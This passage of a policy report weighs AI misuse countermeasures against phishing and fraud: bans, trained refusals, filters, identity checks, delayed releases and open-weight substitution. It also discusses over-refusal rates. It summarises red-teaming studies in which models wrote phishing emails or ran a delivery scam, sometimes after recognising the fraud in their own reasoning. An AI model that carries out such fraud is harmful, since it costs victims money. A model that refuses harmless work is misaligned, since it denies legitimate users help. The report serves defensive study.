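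Simply comparing fast bans with slow ones would be misleading, because investigators probably deal with the most dangerous users first, which could make fast bans appear to cause more harm. A company with more cases than it can investigate at once could choose at random which of several equally serious ones to take first. It could then compare how much harm the abusers investigated first and those investigated later did over the following months, including through any new accounts they opened.

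Researchers could also repeat the Twitter experiment with AI accounts. With an AI company's permission, they could buy accounts every week before and after a large wave of bans, and record the price and the share that still worked. This would show how long the disruption lasted, though not how many people the bans protected.

Google may be able to connect bans with victims more directly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both misuse of Gemini and break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Google could check whether a group breaks in less often after it loses its Gemini accounts, but only among organisations that hire Mandiant.

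## What restrictions on AI models and access to them achieve

AI companies can also act before anyone misuses an account. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users send and receive, verify users' identities, or delay a model's release. Researchers have tested refusals against fraud several times, but there is far less evidence on the other three measures.

### Trained refusals

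A refusal mainly stops people who ask openly for help with a crime and don't know where else to get it. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much help 14 models would give with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. Each test was a fixed series of 12 prompts that followed the crime from planning to expansion, and another AI model graded the responses from 1 to 6.

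About 88.5% of the responses scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Another 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning a criminal could have used the material immediately. Two of the models were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, and someone had removed their safeguards. These two gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of responses, more than four times the rate of the other twelve models.

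Safeguards therefore matter, but they aren't the only reason for the low scores, because even the two altered models usually failed to produce ready-to-use material. The prompts also stayed the same after a refusal, whereas a real criminal could change them.

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether ten current models would carry out a fraud themselves. Each model played the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which the item is free but the buyer has to pay for delivery in advance and nothing arrives. The instructions described the job plainly and never used the word "scam". The same model also played the buyer, with four personalities ranging from trusting to guarded. Each model had 120 conversations:

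| Model | Weights | Refused, or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Closed | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | Closed | 7 | 25 | 88 |
| Muse | Open | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet | Closed | 0 | 78 | 41 |
| Qwen | Open | 0 | 89 | 12 |
| GPT | Closed | 0 | 90 | 29 |
| Nemotron | Open | 0 | 92 | 1 |
| Kimi | Open | 13 | 99 | 4 |
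| GLM | Open | 0 | 102 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 1 | 104 | 2 |

(In the remaining conversations, the buyer walked away or the two sides settled nothing.)

The buyer paid in 76% of conversations with the open-weight models and 40% of those with the closed ones. These rates don't predict how often real people would pay. A model trained to be careful may also play a more suspicious buyer, who would pay less often and so make the model look like a safer seller.

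The number of refusals is a poor measure of safety. Claude Opus refused outright only three times, but it usually offered payment on delivery, which protected the buyer. Claude Sonnet and GPT never refused, and their buyers paid more than three times as often as Opus's. In 133 conversations, the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages but took the money anyway.

Squire's models helped much more readily than those in the earlier test, likely in part because the tasks differed. Half of Mai and colleagues' prompts stated a criminal purpose, while Squire's instructions resembled those for an ordinary but pushy sales job. Determined users sometimes evade the safeguards of models that do refuse. Mainstream chatbots have also written effective phishing emails. In Heiding and Lermen's trial, older volunteers clicked on emails written by Meta AI, Grok and Claude, according to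 Carrier Management (2025).

The downside for legitimate users is over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request. The rate varies by subject. Anthropic's *claude fable 5*, a description of that model's capabilities and safety tests, reports very low over-refusal on ordinary topics. But Anthropic found that another model, Claude Sonnet 5, refused more harmless security-related coding requests than its predecessor, though it also refused malicious ones much more reliably.

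### Filters and ordinary-looking emails

A filter is separate software that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both. It can block misuse that the model fails to refuse, and the company can improve the filter without retraining the model.

Phishing is hard for an AI model's filters to catch because the text is often harmless in itself. "Please review the attached invoice by Friday" is an ordinary email if it comes from the accounts department and a phishing email if it comes from a criminal. The criminal can add the false sender and the link after the model has written the text. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) makes the same point about marketing emails and warns that blocking such text could noticeably interfere with legitimate use. A mail provider is better placed to detect phishing because it can see the sender's address and the link.

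An AI company can look for patterns across many requests. Anderljung and Hazell suggest logging suspicious requests and investigating users who repeatedly produce text suited to phishing. This avoids blocking everyone from writing emails with the model, but it works only after an abuser has produced some phishing emails.

Even a filter that rarely triggers can mostly affect innocent people. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. If the true figure was 4% and one session in 1,000 involved misuse, at least 39 of every 40 sessions that triggered the safeguards would have been legitimate. Anthropic says that the next version, Fable 5.1, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its filters still deliberately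 block some harmless security work.

There seems to be no published measurement of how much phishing these filters prevent.

### Identity checks and delayed releases

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. Anderljung and Hazell propose that AI companies also compare new users with lists of known scammers. Identity checks take up legitimate users' time, reduce their privacy, and exclude people without suitable documents. They also don't stop someone who uses a stolen key.

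No study seems to have measured how identity checks at AI companies affect phishing or fraud. The closest evidence comes from checks on domain names and online accounts, which raised abusers' costs, but many abusers found another supplier or a cheap way around the checks.

Checks on customers are more practical for specialized uses. A company can verify security researchers and give them access with looser filters, which reduces the harm from false alarms. It can't easily do this to prevent phishing, because almost every customer has a legitimate reason to write emails.

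The strictest measure is to hold a model back. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable of their time, until it could improve its misuse filters. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the filters were "not yet at the standard" such models require. Johnson gives the length of the pause as six weeks, but Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the six weeks refer to a separate delay in training the next model and that Anthropic's current models remain available.

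The pause therefore can't reduce phishing that relies on existing models. It could prevent misuse that only the new models make possible, for as long as competitors don't release something similar. Legitimate users have to wait for the same capabilities, and Anthropic loses sales.

### Switching to open-weight models

An abuser who can't use a closed model can download an open-weight one. The open-weight model's developer can't cancel access or make anyone install a safer version. Hosting sites can remove their copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to many casual abusers. Removal won't stop someone who already has the files.

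Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed models, but not by much:

- *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the gap has narrowed to less than a year on prominent benchmarks.
- *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb of six months to a year, and says that open models are noticeably less useful for theoretical physics.
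- *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) sees no sign that closed models are pulling away, and says that open ones already match them on several economically valuable tasks.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones varies by task and by model, which an average doesn't show. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) scored models on defensive security work, such as writing rules to detect attacks. The typical closed model did better than the typical open-weight one on most measures, but the best of each type were within 0.04 points of each other on every measure. The comparison between the best models matters more because an abuser needs only one good open-weight model.

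Criminals use open-weight models. The phishing service EvilTokens, for example, uses Meta's LLaMA to read stolen email. But nobody knows what share of AI-assisted phishing relies on open-weight models, partly because, as Mai and colleagues point out, incident reports rarely name the model.

Phishing doesn't seem to need a frontier model. The German university trial used only small models, and its AI-personalized emails still drew clicks. In Squire's test, Qwen, a fairly small open-weight model, got almost as many payments as GPT. Four of the open-weight models cost less than half a cent per payment.

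*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulated fraud on a social network with 16 models and found that the more capable ones generally succeeded more often. However, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and the closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both among the most successful. If phishing keeps getting more effective as models improve, withholding the newest model might prevent some harm, but only until an open-weight model catches up.

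### Finding new software flaws

Access to a frontier model should matter more for finding unknown software flaws than for writing phishing emails. A phishing email only has to convince a few recipients, but an attacker looking for a flaw competes with defenders who may find and fix it first, and a weaker model may miss the difficult ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's filters a wider safety margin because the model is more capable in this area.

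A short delay in releasing a model can also have a lasting benefit. Suppose a company gives software makers access to a new model six months before the public, and they use it to fix 1,000 flaws. When an open-weight model of similar ability appears, attackers can no longer use those flaws against anyone who has installed the updates. By contrast, a six-month delay in releasing a model that can write phishing emails leaves people about as easy to deceive as before.

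In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) suggest using the gap between frontier and widely available models in this way. This approach works only if defenders use their early access and people install the fixes.

### When to restrict a capability

Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting AI capabilities is easier to justify when other defences aren't enough, when misuse would do great harm, and when the restriction has little effect on legitimate use. They propose judging a restriction by what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff:

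tradeoff = value ratio × targetedness ratio

The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio compares the fraction of each that the restriction removes. (One sentence in the paper inverts the targetedness ratio, but only this version fits the paper's equation.) If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

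An invented example shows how this works for a phishing filter. Suppose one email request in 1,000 is for phishing, each phishing email does $4 of harm on average, and help with an ordinary email is worth 10 cents. The $4 follows from the earlier estimate of 18 victims per 2,200 personalized emails, with a loss of $500 per victim. The value ratio is then about 0.04. If the filter blocks 80% of phishing requests and 2% of ordinary ones, the targetedness ratio is 40:

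0.04 × 40 = 1.6

The filter prevents $1.60 of harm for each dollar of benefit it destroys. If it blocks 4% of ordinary requests instead of 2%, or if abusers can do half of the same harm without the model, that figure falls to $0.80 and the filter does more harm than good.

Anderljung and Hazell think that reducing the harm from AI-written spear phishing emails, for example with better mail filters, may be more effective than restrictions. They still favour offering advanced models only through the developer's own servers, where the company can record suspicious requests.

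Bernardi and colleagues put more weight on adaptation, meaning changes that reduce the harm from an AI capability once it has spread. They argue that restrictions weaken over time as training gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A restriction at a fixed level of capability would therefore apply to more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps to individuals.

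They divide adaptation into three kinds, using spear phishing as an example. Avoidance makes the misuse harder, for instance by hiding employees' contact details. Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, through training, warnings or limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy reduces the damage afterwards, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones so that a thief can't trust what was stolen. Most measures against phishing sites fit this scheme too. Passkeys are a defence, and locking an account before the thief can use it is a remedy.

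But adaptation can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking, and AI is developing much faster. They therefore recommend releasing new models in stages to give people time to prepare. The two papers agree more than they first seem to, and Anderljung is an author of both.

Later evidence on phishing supports the case for adaptation. Open-weight models have come closer to closed ones, and five of the six that Squire tested usually ran the scam as instructed. *Beyond the Binary* argues for a middle course on open-weight releases, between releasing everything and releasing nothing.

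Amodei puts more emphasis on restriction, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards. This argument is most convincing when few developers can build such a system. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Ordinary fraud isn't on that list. Amodei also expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against its misuse, so his position includes some adaptation.

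### Comparing restriction with disruption

A simple formula shows how switching limits a restriction:

share of harm averted by restriction = s × (1 − d × e)

Here, s is the share of the harm due to the model's help, d is the share of abusers who switch to a substitute, and e is the share of the model's help that the substitute provides. The formula assumes that the restriction works perfectly on the original model and that abusers who don't switch get no AI help.

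Disruption, such as a takedown or a ban, can affect only the harm that comes after detection:

share of harm averted by disruption = a × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of harm that would come after detection, and r is the share of that harm that abusers restore with new sites or accounts.

The following comparison is illustrative. For phishing, a is 38%, the share of victims who came after detection in the study of one financial company. For personalized phishing, s is 44%, the share of victims due to AI's help if AI multiplies the number of victims by 1.8. The other inputs are invented.

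| Type of attack | s | d | e | Restriction averts | a | r | Disruption averts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 5% | 80% | 100% | 1% | 38% | 50% | 19% |
| Personalized phishing | 44% | 80% | 95% | 11% | 38% | 50% | 19% |
| Fraud conducted by chatbots | 90% | 80% | 95% | 22% | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Attack through a new software flaw | 80% | 80% | 30% | 61% | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Restriction does little against generic phishing because AI adds little to it. It works best against the software attack, where the substitute for the restricted model is poor and most of the damage comes before detection. In the chatbot case, restriction prevents more harm than faster takedown only because abusers replace their accounts so easily. If every abuser switched to an equally good model, restriction would prevent no harm in any of the four cases.

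The result for personalized phishing depends heavily on the inputs. If only 30% of abusers switched, restriction would avert 31% of the harm, more than disruption would. Restriction would also avert more harm than disruption if abusers restored 80% of the harm after a takedown, because disruption would then avert only 8%.

The share of abusers who switch, d, should be weighted by the harm each one does. Suppose the largest 10% of abusers cause 89% of the harm, the same concentration as in the phishing data. If all of them switch and nobody else does, d is 89%, not 10%. The most harmful abusers could realistically be the ones who switch, because professional criminals have the most to gain from setting up another model.

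The two approaches can be combined. If disruption averts the same share of whatever harm remains after a restriction, together they avert about 28% of the harm from personalized phishing:

1 − (1 − 0.11) × (1 − 0.19) ≈ 0.28

This is slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, 30%, because the restriction already prevents some of the attacks that disruption would have stopped. The approaches reinforce each other if the restriction also makes replacement harder. For example, if identity checks make new accounts so expensive that abusers restore only 20% of the harm after a disruption, instead of 50%, the combined reduction rises to 38%.

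A restriction can also make disruption less effective. Abusers who move to a model on their own computers leave no records with an AI company, so investigators may detect them later. If later detection halved the share of harm that comes after detection, from 38% to 19%, restriction and disruption together would avert about 19% of the harm, no more than disruption alone did before.
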